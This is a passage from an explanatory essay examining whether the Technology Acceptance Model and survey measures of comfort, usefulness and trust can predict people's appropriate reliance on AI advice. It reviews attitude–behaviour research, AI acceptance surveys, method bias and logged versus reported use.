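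Comfortable users: (0.80 × 0.75) + (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.600 + 0.040 = 0.64

Other users: (0.80 × 0.68) + (0.20 × 0.48) = 0.544 + 0.096 = 0.64

Both groups follow 64% of the advice, but in 1,000 disagreements the comfortable users accept 40 wrong answers and the others accept 96. On yes-or-no questions, the comfortable users end up right 760 times and the others 648 times. A researcher who recorded only the 64% would report that comfort has nothing to do with reliance.

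The totals match because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice. Comfortable users are 7 percentage points more likely to follow right advice, which adds 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 points to their total. They are 28 points less likely to follow wrong advice, which subtracts 28 × 0.2 = 5.6 points. Trust and skill together could produce this pattern if trust made comfortable users 7 points more likely to follow any answer and skill made them 35 points less likely to follow a wrong one.

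The two effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence. But the total can mislead even when they don't cancel, because it depends on how accurate the AI is. In the table, each group's habits stay fixed and only the AI's accuracy changes.

| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | Comfortable users follow | Other users follow |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 58% |
| 80% | 64% | 64% |
| 95% | 72% | 67% |

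Depending on how accurate the AI is, the same people with the same habits would appear to show that comfort with technology lowers reliance, has no effect on it, or raises it. Real users would probably grow warier of an AI that was wrong half the time, but two experiments could still reach opposite conclusions about comfort simply because one used a more accurate AI.

### General attitudes and specific acts

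Older research on attitudes gives reason to doubt that a question about technology in general will predict what someone does with one answer from an AI. In a study published in 1934, the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time of strong anti-Chinese feeling. They visited 250 establishments, and only one refused to serve them. LaPiere later wrote to the same establishments, and 118 of the 128 that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. Armitage and Christian (2003), in *From Attitudes to Behaviour*, describe this study and a 1969 review by Allan Wicker, who found an average correlation of only .15 between attitudes and behaviour across 42 studies.

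Fishbein and Ajzen, whose theory Davis had started from, thought that many of these studies had measured the wrong thing. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) described both attitudes and acts by their action, target, context and time. They reviewed the research and concluded that an attitude is strongly related to an act only when the two match on at least the target and the action. This is called the compatibility principle, or the principle of correspondence.

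Armitage and Christian cite research in which women's general attitudes to contraception correlated only .08 with whether they used the pill, while a more specific attitude correlated .57. The general attitude accounted for less than 1% of the variation in behaviour and the specific one for about 32%. Part of this difference may arise because the specific question was close to asking "do you plan to take the pill?", much as Davis's students were asked nearly the same question twice. But a later analysis combining eight studies also found that specific attitudes predicted specific behaviour better than general ones did.

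The statement "I find new technology easy to use" has technology of every kind as its target and use as its action, and it specifies no context or time. A researcher might want to predict whether a paralegal will accept one chatbot's answer about an appeal deadline on a busy afternoon, which is a different action with a different target. One of Davis's ease-of-use statements about the chatbot would match the target, but its action would still be using the program rather than accepting its answers. To match both, the researcher could ask the paralegal how she feels about following this chatbot when it contradicts her.

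General questions are better suited to predicting general patterns of behaviour. Comfort with technology might predict how many new programs someone tries in a year, because differences between programs partly average out. By this reasoning, the access mechanism is more likely to hold than the trust mechanism, at least when researchers count use over a long period and across many tools.

The compatibility principle is weaker evidence against the skill mechanism, because it concerns attitudes. A skill can affect a particular act without any matching attitude. For example, someone good at arithmetic can notice a wrong total on a bill without having any feelings about the bill. If comfort predicts how people handle wrong answers, that may be because comfortable people also tend to be more skilled, in which case a direct test of the skill would probably predict better.

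Overreliance is also hard to predict from intentions. Ajzen acknowledged, in a passage that Armitage and Christian quote, that the theory of reasoned action was for purely voluntary behaviour. When the paralegal accepts a wrong answer, she does so voluntarily, but she doesn't intend to accept a wrong answer because she thinks it is right. Questions about her plans therefore can't distinguish accepting a right answer from accepting a wrong one that looks right to her.

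### Whether the model fits AI

Some critics think AI breaks the assumptions behind TAM altogether. Gourlay-Bertrand, Fleury and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Challenges the Foundations of Technology Acceptance Models*, argue that AI differs from earlier systems because it learns, adapts and acts, and increasingly takes part in decisions. Costa and colleagues argue more narrowly that researchers developed acceptance theory for programs with predictable outputs, whereas generative AI gives varying and sometimes unreliable outputs that users have to check.

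This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. By 1995, researchers had applied TAM to expert systems, whose advice can be wrong. TAM2 included the perceived quality of a system's output. However, a single usefulness rating now has to cover more varied performance. A file editor does roughly the same job every time, so a user can form a settled view of it, but a chatbot may be excellent at summarising a contract and bad at counting the days to a deadline. A paralegal who rates the chatbot five out of seven for usefulness has averaged over both tasks, so her rating is a poor guide to what she will do with its next answer.

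A more serious objection is that TAM measures the wrong outcome for AI advice. In *Quo vadis, TAM?*, Benbasat and Barki (2007) criticized TAM researchers for measuring use only as an amount or frequency. They wanted studies of what people do with a system, including how they learn it, adapt it and find new purposes for it. They also thought researchers should check whether a system is useful, as well as whether people believe it is. Both points apply more strongly to AI, because ignoring an answer is sometimes better than following it.

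In *The Legacy of the Technology Acceptance Model*, published in the same 2007 volume of the *Journal of the Association for Information Systems*, Bagozzi wanted to replace the model's account of decisions. He had written one of the 1989 TAM articles with Davis. He objected that TAM treats use as the final goal, when people normally use a program to achieve something else. He proposed a model that starts from goals and includes self-regulation, meaning that people can reflect on a desire and decide not to act on it. The paralegal's goal, for example, is a correct brief filed on time, and checking a tempting AI answer before she accepts it is a form of self-regulation. But his proposal concerns how people decide to act, and someone with the right goal and great self-control can still miss an error.

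Chatbots also create a problem for the ease-of-use questions. Typing a sentence is easy for almost everyone who can write, and if nearly all users give a chatbot six or seven out of seven, the scores can't do much to tell them apart. The correlation of .45 that Davis found between ease of use and reported use would fall to about .24 if the spread of ease scores halved and the underlying link stayed the same. Ease would still matter, in the sense that people would give up on a chatbot that was hard to use. It just wouldn't explain why one person uses it more than another. (Surveys of AI users bear on how often this happens.)

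Costa and colleagues' definition of ease avoids some of this problem because it includes the effort of writing prompts, interpreting outputs and fitting them into one's work. People probably differ far more in how easy they find these tasks than in how easy they find typing a question. However, a user who never checks the output may find interpreting it effortless, so a high score could reflect either skill or overreliance.

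Finally, TAM explains whether people choose to use a technology, and many people no longer make that choice with AI. An employer may require staff to use an AI system, or a software company may put AI answers at the top of a page people would open anyway. In these cases, people's intention to use AI explains little about whether they use it. Benbasat and Barki called compulsory use a "nagging limitation" for studies that measure the amount of use. They proposed studying behaviour that remains voluntary even when use is compulsory, such as learning and adapting. Accepting or rejecting an answer is another example, and it may be the main choice left to users where AI is compulsory. The access mechanism also largely disappears in these settings, so any effect of comfort on reliance would have to come through trust or skill.

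Some criticisms of TAM are less relevant to reliance. Mogaji, Viglia and colleagues, in *Is it the end of the Technology Acceptance Model* (2024), criticise its use in research on hotels and tourism. They find it too static for technologies that change quickly and too focused on individuals, when managers, staff and guests all influence what a hotel adopts. Guests may also resist an efficient service robot because they miss the human contact. These problems might make TAM a poor predictor of adoption, but they have little to do with whether a guest believes a robot's wrong directions. Mogaji and colleagues' objection to self-reports is more relevant. People may give answers that make them look good, so they want researchers to observe behaviour and measure actual use. Their article is a critical essay without data, and they still expect usefulness and ease of use to remain important.

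Defenders of TAM accept much of this. Venkatesh, Davis and Morris (2007), in *Dead Or Alive?*, considered studies that merely repeated TAM with small changes a dead end, but thought the model robust enough to serve as a base for new theories. By their count, researchers had applied it to more than 50 technologies. Goodhue (2007), in *Comment on Benbasat and Barki's "Quo Vadis TAM" article*, agreed that the field had perhaps overworked TAM, but stressed how valuable it had been. The model remains dominant, though this shows its popularity more than its fit. In Gourlay-Bertrand and colleagues' review, which covered 155 publications on AI acceptance among about 12,000 on technology acceptance, TAM and UTAUT accounted for nearly 70% of studies.

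The best defense of TAM is that Davis designed it to explain adoption, so it hasn't failed if it doesn't predict something else. This seems to answer the objections about wrong answers and the dangers of more use. Both concern how people apply the model, and a researcher who wants to know which employees will try a chatbot can reasonably set them aside. The defense is weaker against the objections that AI is easy for everyone to use and that its use can be compulsory, because these affect predictions of adoption too. TAM should work best for AI that people are free to ignore and that takes some effort to learn. For example, it fits a programmer deciding whether to set up a complicated coding agent better than someone reading an AI summary they didn't ask for.

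### Adding trust to the model

Gefen and colleagues added trust to TAM in 2003. They reasoned that an online shopper deals with both a website and the company behind it. TAM covers the website, so they kept its beliefs about usefulness and ease of use and added trust in the company. In their data, trust was as important as the two TAM beliefs in explaining whether experienced customers intended to use a shop's site again. Four things built trust: ease of use, the belief that the shop had nothing to gain by cheating, safety mechanisms on the site, and a typical interface.

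Trust in the study of shopping sites is a different attitude from trust in an AI's answers. The study defined trust as the expectation that others won't take advantage of the situation, and a footnote excludes trust in a technology because a technology has no integrity or benevolence. The paralegal might trust a chatbot's maker with her client's documents but doubt most of the chatbot's answers about the law. The finding that ease of use builds trust therefore supports the trust mechanism only by analogy, since the study can't show whether an easy-to-use chatbot also makes people trust its answers.

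In a companion study, *Inexperience and experience with online stores* (2003), Gefen, Karahanna and Straub found that trust influenced both potential and repeat customers' intentions to buy, while usefulness influenced only repeat customers. Something similar could happen with AI, since people who have never used a chatbot have little basis for judging how useful it is. If so, comfort might affect reliance more when people first use AI than later, and an experiment with newcomers would overstate the importance of comfort for regular users.

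Neither study can predict appropriate reliance, because their outcome is an intention and the model doesn't include whether the shop deserved the customer's trust. It predicts the same intention to return whether the customer trusts an honest shop or a dishonest one. If a researcher replaced the shop with a chatbot, the model would predict that people who trusted it more would use it more, whether or not its answers were right.

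Benbasat and Barki listed trust among some fifteen additions to TAM, along with computer anxiety, self-efficacy and playfulness. They argued that most of this work explains one set of beliefs by another and creates an "illusion of progress". Straub and Burton-Jones (2007), in *Veni, Vidi, Vici*, warned that TAM's links could also be artefacts of common method bias, the inflated agreement between answers that people give on the same form. The same bias could inflate correlations with a trust scale added to that form.

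The Automation Acceptance Model addresses reliance more directly. Mahtab Ghazizadeh, John Lee and Linda Ng Boyle proposed it in *Extending the Technology Acceptance Model to Assess Automation* (2012). It adds to the Technology Acceptance Model the fit between the automation and the user's task, and trust in the automation itself, which Gefen and colleagues had left out. It also treats acceptance as changing over time, because using a system affects people's beliefs about it, and those beliefs affect how they use it next.

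This feedback can help users adjust their trust to the chatbot's accuracy. If the chatbot gets a deadline wrong and the paralegal notices, she should trust it less and check it more. But she can learn only from the errors she notices. Suppose the chatbot is right in 80 answers out of 100. A user who catches all 20 errors will think it is right 80% of the time, while a user who catches only 5 will think it is right 95% of the time and may become more confident in that mistaken figure with more experience. Whether experience improves or worsens reliance depends on the user's ability to spot errors, and the Automation Acceptance Model does not include a measure of that ability.

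Even accurate trust in the system as a whole can at best predict how often people follow the AI. To predict appropriate reliance, either extension would also need information about each answer, including whether it was right and whether the user had any way to tell. The model would then describe how people judge advice, and Davis's two beliefs might be only a small part of it.

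## Surveys that predict the intention to use AI

Most research on why people accept AI uses questionnaires. People rate how useful and easy to use an AI system is, then how much they intend to use it. The two ratings usually correlate well, but some of the correlation comes from how researchers ask the questions. Hardly any of these surveys record what people did with an AI system's answers.

In *What factors contribute to the acceptance of artificial intelligence?*, Kelly, Kaye and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2023) reviewed 60 studies with 58,179 participants, more than a third of whom came from a single survey. They defined acceptance as the intention or willingness to use, buy or try something. Intention was the most common outcome, with 26 mentions. Nine mentions were of "actual" use, which was not necessarily measured from logs. Fifty of the studies were online questionnaires, seven were interviews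 and one reanalysed older survey data, so only the remaining two, which used mixed methods, could have recorded use from a source other than the users' own accounts.

Usefulness, ease of use, attitude and trust all predicted acceptance in several industries. Among studies that added attitude to TAM as a direct cause of intention, however, seven found a link and four found none. In 38 of the 60 studies, researchers did not define AI for participants or did not report doing so. Kelly and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to know whether people accept real AI or their own idea of it. They also call for research in natural settings to find out which model best predicts adoption, because most of the studies relied on self-reports. Their search ended in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, so it does not cover studies of today's chatbots.

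### Usefulness and ease in surveys of AI users

TAM's main links hold for current AI tools, at least among ratings. In *The technology acceptance model and adopter type analysis*, Ibrahim, Münscher and colleagues surveyed 1,007 people between October 2023 and February 2024. Most were students or full-time employees, and all had used AI at least once. The researchers restored attitude to its place in Davis's original model, between the two beliefs (usefulness and ease of use) and the intention to use AI. Usefulness predicted attitude with a standardised coefficient of .34, which means that people one standard deviation higher in usefulness were on average .34 standard deviations higher in attitude, with the model's other predictors held constant. Ease of use predicted attitude with a standardised coefficient of .22 and usefulness with one of .56.

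Attitude then predicted intention with a coefficient of .73. Because it was the only predictor of intention in the model, it accounts for .73 squared, or 53%, of the variation in intention. That is high for social research, but both variables are ratings of the same thing, one of whether using AI is a good idea and one of whether the person plans to do it.

Pitts and Motamedi (*What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*, 2026) found an even closer fit among 229 undergraduates at a large public university. They added trust, enjoyment and the subjective norm to the two TAM beliefs, and the five together accounted for 70% of the variation in how strongly students intended to use chatbots for learning. Usefulness had the largest coefficient, .385, followed by enjoyment at .247. Ease of use had a direct coefficient of .142, which was not statistically significant (p = .069). If ease of use had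 no direct link with intention, about 7% of samples would still give a coefficient at least this far from zero, which is above the usual 5% cut-off.

Pitts and Motamedi conclude that ease of use affects intention through usefulness. Students who find a chatbot easier to use also find it more useful (.301), and those who find it more useful have a stronger intention to use it (.385). The product of these coefficients, .116, is the size of the indirect effect. It is slightly smaller than the direct coefficient, which was not statistically significant. The direct coefficient is less certain, with a plausible range from about zero to .30. The survey therefore doesn't rule out a direct link between ease and intention, and a larger sample might well have revealed one. Davis reached a similar conclusion in 1989 from the same kind of evidence.

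The beliefs also overlap, which makes it hard to tell how much each one predicts intention. The other four beliefs accounted for about 80% of the variation in usefulness ratings, so few students rated a chatbot as useful without also finding it trustworthy, easy and enjoyable. Trust and usefulness were the hardest to separate, scoring .904 on an index of how nearly two scales measure the same thing, just above the usual limit of .90. Trust had almost no direct link with intention (.077) but an indirect one of .256, mostly through usefulness. Trust may make a chatbot seem useful, as the model assumes, or the two scales may have measured the same opinion.

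The direct link may be weak because most users find chatbots so easy that their ease ratings barely differ. Ratings of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office programs, don't fit this explanation well. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff of a German research organisation that had given 550 people licences. On a scale from −3 to +3, average ease ratings ranged from 0.74 to 1.31, equivalent to 4.7 to 5.3 on Davis's seven-point scale. These averages leave plenty of room for users' ratings to differ. But Copilot may be harder to use than a plain chatbot because it works inside several other programs, so the explanation could still hold for the students.

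The Copilot survey ran twice, with 106 respondents at the end of 2024 and 90 the following spring. Among scientific staff, average usefulness rose from 0.42 to 1.09 and ease from 0.74 to 1.31, both by a little under half a standard deviation. Among administrative staff, usefulness rose from 0.94 to 1.35, which could be chance in a group of 40, and ease hardly changed. Schmidt and colleagues interpret the rise among scientists as a sign of learning. But few people answered both surveys, so the averages describe mostly different people. If scientists who disliked Copilot stopped using it and ignored the second invitation, the average would have risen without anyone changing their mind. Microsoft also updated Copilot eight times during the period.

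Respondents in both surveys strongly disagreed that wrong output from Copilot had caused harm, with averages between −2.29 and −2.47. They may have checked its output well, or they may have missed some of the errors, since people can only report harm they noticed.

Wolfe and colleagues found a much weaker link between usefulness and intention in a workplace than the student survey did. They gave their extended UTAUT questionnaire to the 1,256 employees of a consulting firm who already used AI. Performance expectancy, UTAUT's version of usefulness, correlated .64 with attitude but only .30 with intention, compared with .80 between usefulness and intention among the students. One reason is the intention scale's poor reliability (.63). Correcting for unreliability in both scales gives .30 ÷ √(.81 × .63) = .42, still about half the students' figure. The sample may explain some of the rest, because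 people who use AI every day probably intend to continue whatever they think of it, which leaves little variation in intention to predict. Wolfe and colleagues compared groups of employees and did not test whether any of the beliefs leads to intention, so their survey can't confirm or refute UTAUT's claim that they do.

Other surveys use TAM's questions without testing the relationships TAM predicts between the answers. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (Zhou, Hoda and Ling, 2026) surveyed 275 Australians about AI summaries of medical consultations. About 76% agreed that the summaries could save time, 72% agreed that they would be easy to read, and 64% said they were likely to consent to them in future. The paper reports agreement rates but no coefficients, so it doesn't show whether the people who expected the summaries to be easy to read were also those who would consent.

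| Survey | Sample | Outcome | Usefulness | Ease of use | Variation in intention explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim, Münscher and colleagues | 1,007 people with AI experience | Rated intention | .34, through attitude | .22, through attitude | 53% |
| Pitts and Motamedi | 229 undergraduates | Rated intention | .385 | .142 (not significant) | 70% |
| Wolfe and colleagues | 1,256 AI users at a consulting firm | Rated intention | Correlation of .30 | Not tested | Not tested |
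| Schmidt and colleagues | 106 and 90 Copilot licence holders | None beyond the beliefs | – | – | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | 275 Australian adults | Rated likelihood of consent | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The Australian survey also included a small test of whether people's stated attitudes match their preferences. Participants compared two summaries of the same consultation, one by GPT-4 and one by a general practitioner, without being told which was which. About 71% said they would rather receive the AI's summary, and only 54% correctly guessed which one it was. Yet 42% had agreed that suspecting a summary came from AI would lower their trust in it. Because 71% and 42% add up to 113%, at least 13% of participants must have both expressed this distrust and preferred the AI's summary. They weren't necessarily inconsistent, since distrust of suspected AI text needn't affect how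 someone judges its wording. The test used only one pair of short summaries, so the result is weak evidence about AI summaries in general, but it shows that a general statement about AI can be a poor guide to how people judge a particular output.

### A rating called reliance

A study can seem to be about reliance because of what it calls its outcome. Chua, Pal and Banerjee (2023), in *AI-enabled investment advice*, write that when risk is low, a favourable attitude to AI seems enough to promote "algorithmic reliance". Their 368 participants, all with some experience of investing in shares, imagined that they wanted to add to their portfolios. A fictional AI system then recommended that half of them buy a blue-chip share, from a large and stable company, and that the other half buy a penny stock, whose price can swing wildly.

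Participants rated three statements, such as "I intend to accept the call based on AI recommendation", from 1 to 7, but did not buy or decline the share. "Algorithmic reliance" in this study is therefore a behavioural intention. The study could not have measured reliance, let alone appropriate reliance, because participants gave no answer of their own before the advice and had no money at stake, and because the recommendation was neither right nor wrong.

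In the whole sample, attitude predicted this intention with a coefficient of .54, while trust and perceived accuracy were not significantly related to it. Chua and colleagues then tested risk as a moderator. The coefficient for attitude was .45 in the low-risk group and .39 in the high-risk group, a difference they report as highly significant (t = 4.08).

The published numbers don't support this. The two coefficients differ by .06. Their standard errors, which measure how much each would vary from sample to sample, are .14 and .12, and these combine to √(.14² + .12²) = .18. The difference is about a third of its standard error, and researchers usually look for at least about two standard errors. The same calculation gives ratios of 1.4 for trust and 1.75 for perceived accuracy, compared with published values of about 21 and 25. The mistake was probably to treat the standard errors as standard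 deviations, which adjusts for sample size twice, because doing so roughly reproduces the published values.

Risk may still have mattered. The model accounted for 62% of the variation in intention in the high-risk group and only 12% in the low-risk group, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The coefficients can't show which belief was responsible for the gap. But the groups differed in ways that random assignment should rarely produce. The low-risk group was five years older on average, and all 23 participants who had only school qualifications were in the high-risk group. These differences might explain part of the gap.

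The order of the questions also complicates the claim that attitude leads to intention. Participants rated their intention first, then their trust, the AI's accuracy and finally their attitude to AI investment advice. Someone who had just said they would follow the AI may have been reluctant to then say that following AI was a bad idea.

### Answers that share a method

The bias that Straub and Burton-Jones warned about comes from common-method variance, which is variation in answers that reflects how people respond to a questionnaire rather than what it is meant to measure. Some people choose high numbers whatever the question is. Others try to be consistent, want to please the researcher, or are in a good mood.

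A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a share *m* of the variation in both scales comes from the same habit of answering, which is unrelated to what people believe. Then:

Observed correlation = (1 − *m*) × true correlation + *m*

If *m* is .25 and the true correlation between usefulness and intention is .50, the observed correlation is .75 × .50 + .25 = .625. Usefulness would seem to account for 39% of the variation in intention when it accounts for 25%. If the two were unrelated, they would still correlate at .25. The bias is smaller when the true correlation is high. For example, a true correlation of .80 would be observed as .85.

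Researchers can reduce some of these effects. Pitts and Motamedi presented their 24 items in random order. This makes it harder for students to see which answers ought to match, but it doesn't reduce the effects of mood or a preference for high numbers. Chua and colleagues used Harman's one-factor test, which checks whether a single factor underlies all the answers. They found more than one factor and concluded that method bias was not a problem. That result is weak evidence against bias, since a questionnaire on five different topics would produce several factors even if people's answering habits had raised every correlation in it.

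Sharma, Yetton and Crawford (2009), in *Estimating the Effect of Common Method Variance*, tested TAM by comparing published correlations between perceived usefulness and use across studies. They sorted the correlations by how susceptible each measure of use was to method effects. Computer records were the least susceptible, followed by self-reported hours, then agree-or-disagree statements, which look just like the usefulness items. The correlations tended to rise in that order, and susceptibility accounted for 56% of their variation across studies.

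How studies measured use explains a large part of why some find higher correlations than others, but this doesn't mean that 56% of every TAM correlation is false. Some of the difference may be genuine, because a log of hours and a statement such as "I use the system a lot" don't measure quite the same thing. The comparison can't be repeated for intention, since no computer records what people intend. For surveys of AI whose only outcome is intention, the result is a reason for suspicion but doesn't provide a figure to subtract from their correlations.

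### Questions that mean nearly the same

Two questions can also correlate because they have similar meanings. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked full-time workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions the worker asked for help, and in others the helper offered it unprompted. One scale then measured willingness to accept help, with items such as "I would use the help from ChatGPT", and another measured expected performance, with items such as "Using ChatGPT increases my productivity".

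The two scales correlated .73 among 761 people in the first study and .77 among 571 in the second. The wording alone would lead us to expect a high correlation, because few people would say that a tool makes them more productive and then refuse to use it. The correlation therefore does not by itself show that expecting a benefit makes people willing to accept help. The items within each scale are even more alike. The four willingness items cover whether the person would allow, use, accept and implement the help, and have a reliability of .98.

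The first study suggests that similar meaning isn't the only reason the two scales correlate. For half of the participants, the helper was a colleague called Taylor, who wrote to them on Microsoft Teams. These participants rated their willingness to accept Taylor's help, but the performance items asked about Microsoft Teams. Although accepting a colleague's help is quite different from finding a messaging program useful, the correlation in the whole sample was only slightly lower than in the second study, where everyone rated the same AI tool on both scales. A general tendency to answer positively could explain this. The evidence is weak, however, because there are no separate correlations for the two halves of the sample.

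Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, tested how the meaning of survey items affects people's answers. They took established questionnaires on leadership, motivation and work outcomes, and used language-processing algorithms to calculate how similar the items were in meaning, from their text alone. They then compared these similarities with the answers of real respondents. Similarity in meaning accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in the response patterns, including the relations between supposed causes and supposed effects.

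The algorithms could predict which items would correlate, but not which people would give high ratings, because a chatbot questionnaire's wording contains no information about whether a particular student likes chatbots. It may be possible to tell from the wording that a student who rates usefulness highly will probably rate intention highly too, which is the relation researchers use TAM surveys to find.

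Gefen and Larsen (2017), in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, applied the idea to TAM. They used latent semantic analysis, which estimates how close words are in meaning from the texts in which they occur together. They trained it on newspaper articles unrelated to TAM, calculated the closeness of the words in TAM's items, and analysed the results as if they were survey data. They could reconstruct the model to a significant extent without any survey responses.

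Real survey answers fitted the model significantly better than the newspaper data did, so people's answers contain information that the language alone does not. Gefen and Larsen didn't intend their result as an attack on TAM. They regarded the closeness of its items partly as a sign of good measurement, and proposed controlling for it statistically. But if ordinary English already connects "useful" with "use", a good fit in each new survey of students, consultants or investors adds little evidence for the theory.

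Overlap in meaning is a separate problem from common-method variance and has a different remedy. If a researcher asked about usefulness in January and about intention in February, a passing mood would not affect both sets of answers, but the questions would still mean much the same thing.

Arnulf and colleagues' algorithms failed to predict the answers to one questionnaire, a personality test whose items are less closely related in meaning. A statement about enjoying new devices also has little meaning in common with a plan to use a particular chatbot. Affinity for technology interaction, a general measure of comfort, should therefore correlate less with intention than perceived usefulness does, but any correlation is less likely to come from the wording. A modest correlation could be more informative than one of .77 between two scales about the same tool.

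### How large is the bias?

Some researchers think critics exaggerate method bias. Malhotra, Kim and Patil (2006), in *Common Method Variance in IS Research*, found some bias in a survey of 227 people, but it was not substantial. They then reanalysed 216 correlations from published information systems studies. Method bias had inflated the correlations by around .10 or less, and most of the significant ones remained significant after the adjustment. The links in the larger models also changed little.

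They used a marker variable, a measure that should be unrelated to the others in the questionnaire. If it correlates with them, the researchers treat that correlation as the effect of the shared method and remove it from the other correlations. In the earlier example, a marker would correlate .25 with the other scales, and the corrected correlation would be (.625 − .25) ÷ (1 − .25) = .50, the true value. The method works well if the marker is unrelated to the other measures and people's answering habits affect it as much as they affect the other questions. If people answer the marker more carefully, or it has a different response format, the correction will be too small.

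Critics also tend to overlook random error, such as tired or careless answers, which lowers correlations and so offsets some of the inflation from a shared method. If both scales in the example had a reliability of .80, the inflated .625 would fall to .80 × .625 = .50, and the two errors would happen to cancel exactly. This defence is weaker for scales with very high reliability, such as Harari and Amir's, because they have little random error to offset the inflation.

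The defenders are probably right that method bias doesn't create the link between usefulness and intention. Subtracting a full .10 from Harari and Amir's first correlation still leaves a strong correlation of .63. Sharma and colleagues' result is compatible with this because it concerned use, which computer records can measure independently of the questionnaire. But a marker variable can't correct for similar meaning, because researchers choose it for its different meaning, so the reply barely addresses the semantic criticism. That criticism is the more serious of the two for surveys of AI acceptance, since it would apply even if people answered every question honestly and carefully.

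### What ratings can establish

A survey is the right method for studying opinions. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 88% of respondents said they would be more comfortable with an AI summary if their doctor reviewed it first, and 91% thought clinicians should remain responsible for its accuracy. A hospital deciding how to introduce such summaries could use these answers without knowing whether they predict anything, because patients' comfort matters in itself.

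Surveys can also show how groups differ, as long as reported use isn't mistaken for recorded use. At the consulting firm, 50% of consultants and 70% of directors said they used AI in their work, while years of professional experience made no clear difference. This is some evidence, though from only one firm, that newcomers to a profession are not its main users of AI.

With random assignment, a survey can show what causes a change in ratings. Harari and Amir randomly assigned people to read about ChatGPT offering unrequested help or about asking it for help. Average willingness to accept the help was 4.91 out of 7 when it was unrequested and 5.43 when it was requested. People who tend to give high ratings should be about equally common in both groups, so that tendency can't explain the difference. Reading about unrequested help made people say they were less willing to accept it. Harari and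 Amir acknowledge that they measured stated intentions and can't establish whether the effect would reduce actual adoption.

Surveys could easily test whether people who are comfortable with technology in general find AI easier to use, more useful or more trustworthy, which is the first step in the trust mechanism. The nearest result comes from Ibrahim, Münscher and colleagues, who measured personality. People more open to new experiences found AI slightly easier to use (.15), but openness, neuroticism and conscientiousness together accounted for only 4% of the variation in ease of use. If comfort with technology predicted ease of use no better than this, it would have little influence on reliance by this route. It may well predict it better, though, because comfort is much more closely related to ease of use than personality is. Zhou and colleagues asked about both enjoyment of new technology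 and willingness to consent to AI summaries, but do not report a correlation between the two.

People who rate an AI system very highly can still differ in what they do with its answers. Pitts and Motamedi point out that a student may find a chatbot useful because it explains the course material, or because its answers save the work of understanding the material. Both students can give it five out of five and intend to use it every day, but the second is probably more likely to hand in a wrong answer.

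## Acceptance scores compared with computer-recorded use before generative AI

Long before generative AI, researchers could compare people's answers on a TAM questionnaire with office computers' records of their use. People who rate a system as useful tend to use it more, but perceived usefulness is much more weakly linked to recorded use than to self-reported use. Perceived ease of use, the TAM belief closest to comfort with technology, has an even weaker link to recorded use.

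### Three comparisons from the 1990s

Straub, Limayem and Karahanna-Evaristo (1995), in *Measuring System Usage*, studied people who used voice mail at work. They measured use from both users' reports and computer records, and tested whether the two measured the same thing. They had expected a strong relationship and didn't find one, so they recommended treating reported and recorded use as separate variables. When they put each into a modified version of TAM, beliefs about usefulness and ease of use were related to reported use but had distinctly weaker links with recorded use.

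This result casts doubt on earlier evidence for the model, including Davis's IBM study, which used only self-reports. Several other explanations would leave TAM intact, so Straub and colleagues did not dismiss such findings as artefacts of self-report, though they wrote that it was tempting. One such explanation is that a log may count the wrong thing. For example, an employee who calls voice mail twice a day to work through a full box of messages may depend on it more than a colleague who calls ten times and usually finds the box empty, but a count of calls would rank the colleague as the heavier user.

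Szajna's study of email, *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, measured people's beliefs about its usefulness and ease of use, their intentions to use it, and their recorded use 15 weeks later. The word-processor study by Davis and colleagues had about the same delay but relied on students' own reports of use. Szajna concluded that the technology acceptance model was a valuable tool for predicting intentions, but that reported use might not be an acceptable substitute for actual use. She also suggested adding experience with the system to it.

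Neither study measures how accurately people report their own use. *Biases in Retrospective Self-Reports of Time Use* (Collopy, 1996) compared 401 managers' and professionals' estimates of their computer use with two kinds of log. On average, they reported 3.9 hours a day. The log of interactive use, which covers time spent actively working with the system, showed 2.7 hours. The log of connect time, which also covers time when a session is open but the person is doing something else, showed 4.0 hours.

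Whether these people exaggerated therefore depends on how they understood the question. If they were estimating active use, they overstated it by 44%, but if they were estimating how long they were connected, the group's average was almost exactly right. Even so, half of them missed their own connect time by 47% or more, an error of nearly two hours for someone connected for four.

Light users overestimated their use and heavy users underestimated it, so the estimates were closer together than the recorded figures. Some of this would happen even if people's memories were unbiased, because a person whose log covers an unusually quiet period will look like a light user who overestimates.

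This kind of compression can leave a correlation unchanged. Suppose three people use a system for 1, 4 and 7 hours a day and report 2.5, 4 and 5.5. Their reports correlate perfectly with their actual use. But the gap between the lightest and heaviest user has shrunk from six hours to three, so a researcher comparing the average use of people who are and aren't comfortable with technology could find half the real difference. Error that varies unpredictably from person to person does weaken a correlation, and Collopy found plenty of that too.

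The same study contains a result that goes against the other two. When Collopy used people's own estimates, satisfaction with the system had no statistically significant relationship with the amount of use. When he used logged connect time, the relationship was significant. Here the attitude was more clearly related to recorded use than to reported use. (One result can fall just above the significance threshold and the other just below it, so the two correlations may not have differed much.)

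This is probably because estimates of hours contain a lot of random error, which can hide a real relationship, while common-method variance mostly inflates correlations with agree-or-disagree ratings of use. Using logs can therefore raise a correlation when they replace estimates of hours and lower it when they replace ratings.

### Turner and colleagues' count of 79 studies

By the 2000s there were enough studies to examine how often TAM predicts use. In *Does the Technology Acceptance Model predict Actual Use?*, Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010) searched six digital libraries for studies that had measured use as well as TAM's variables, which excluded the many studies that measured only intention. They found 79 studies in 73 articles, some with self-reported use and some with computer-recorded use.

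They then used vote counting, which means they calculated what share of the tests linking TAM variables to use were statistically significant. Pooling the effects, by averaging the sizes of the links and giving larger studies more weight, would have been more informative. But pooling is difficult when one study reports a simple correlation, another a regression coefficient and a third a path coefficient from a model with six other variables. A coefficient depends on which other variables the researchers hold constant, so an average of these numbers has no clear meaning.

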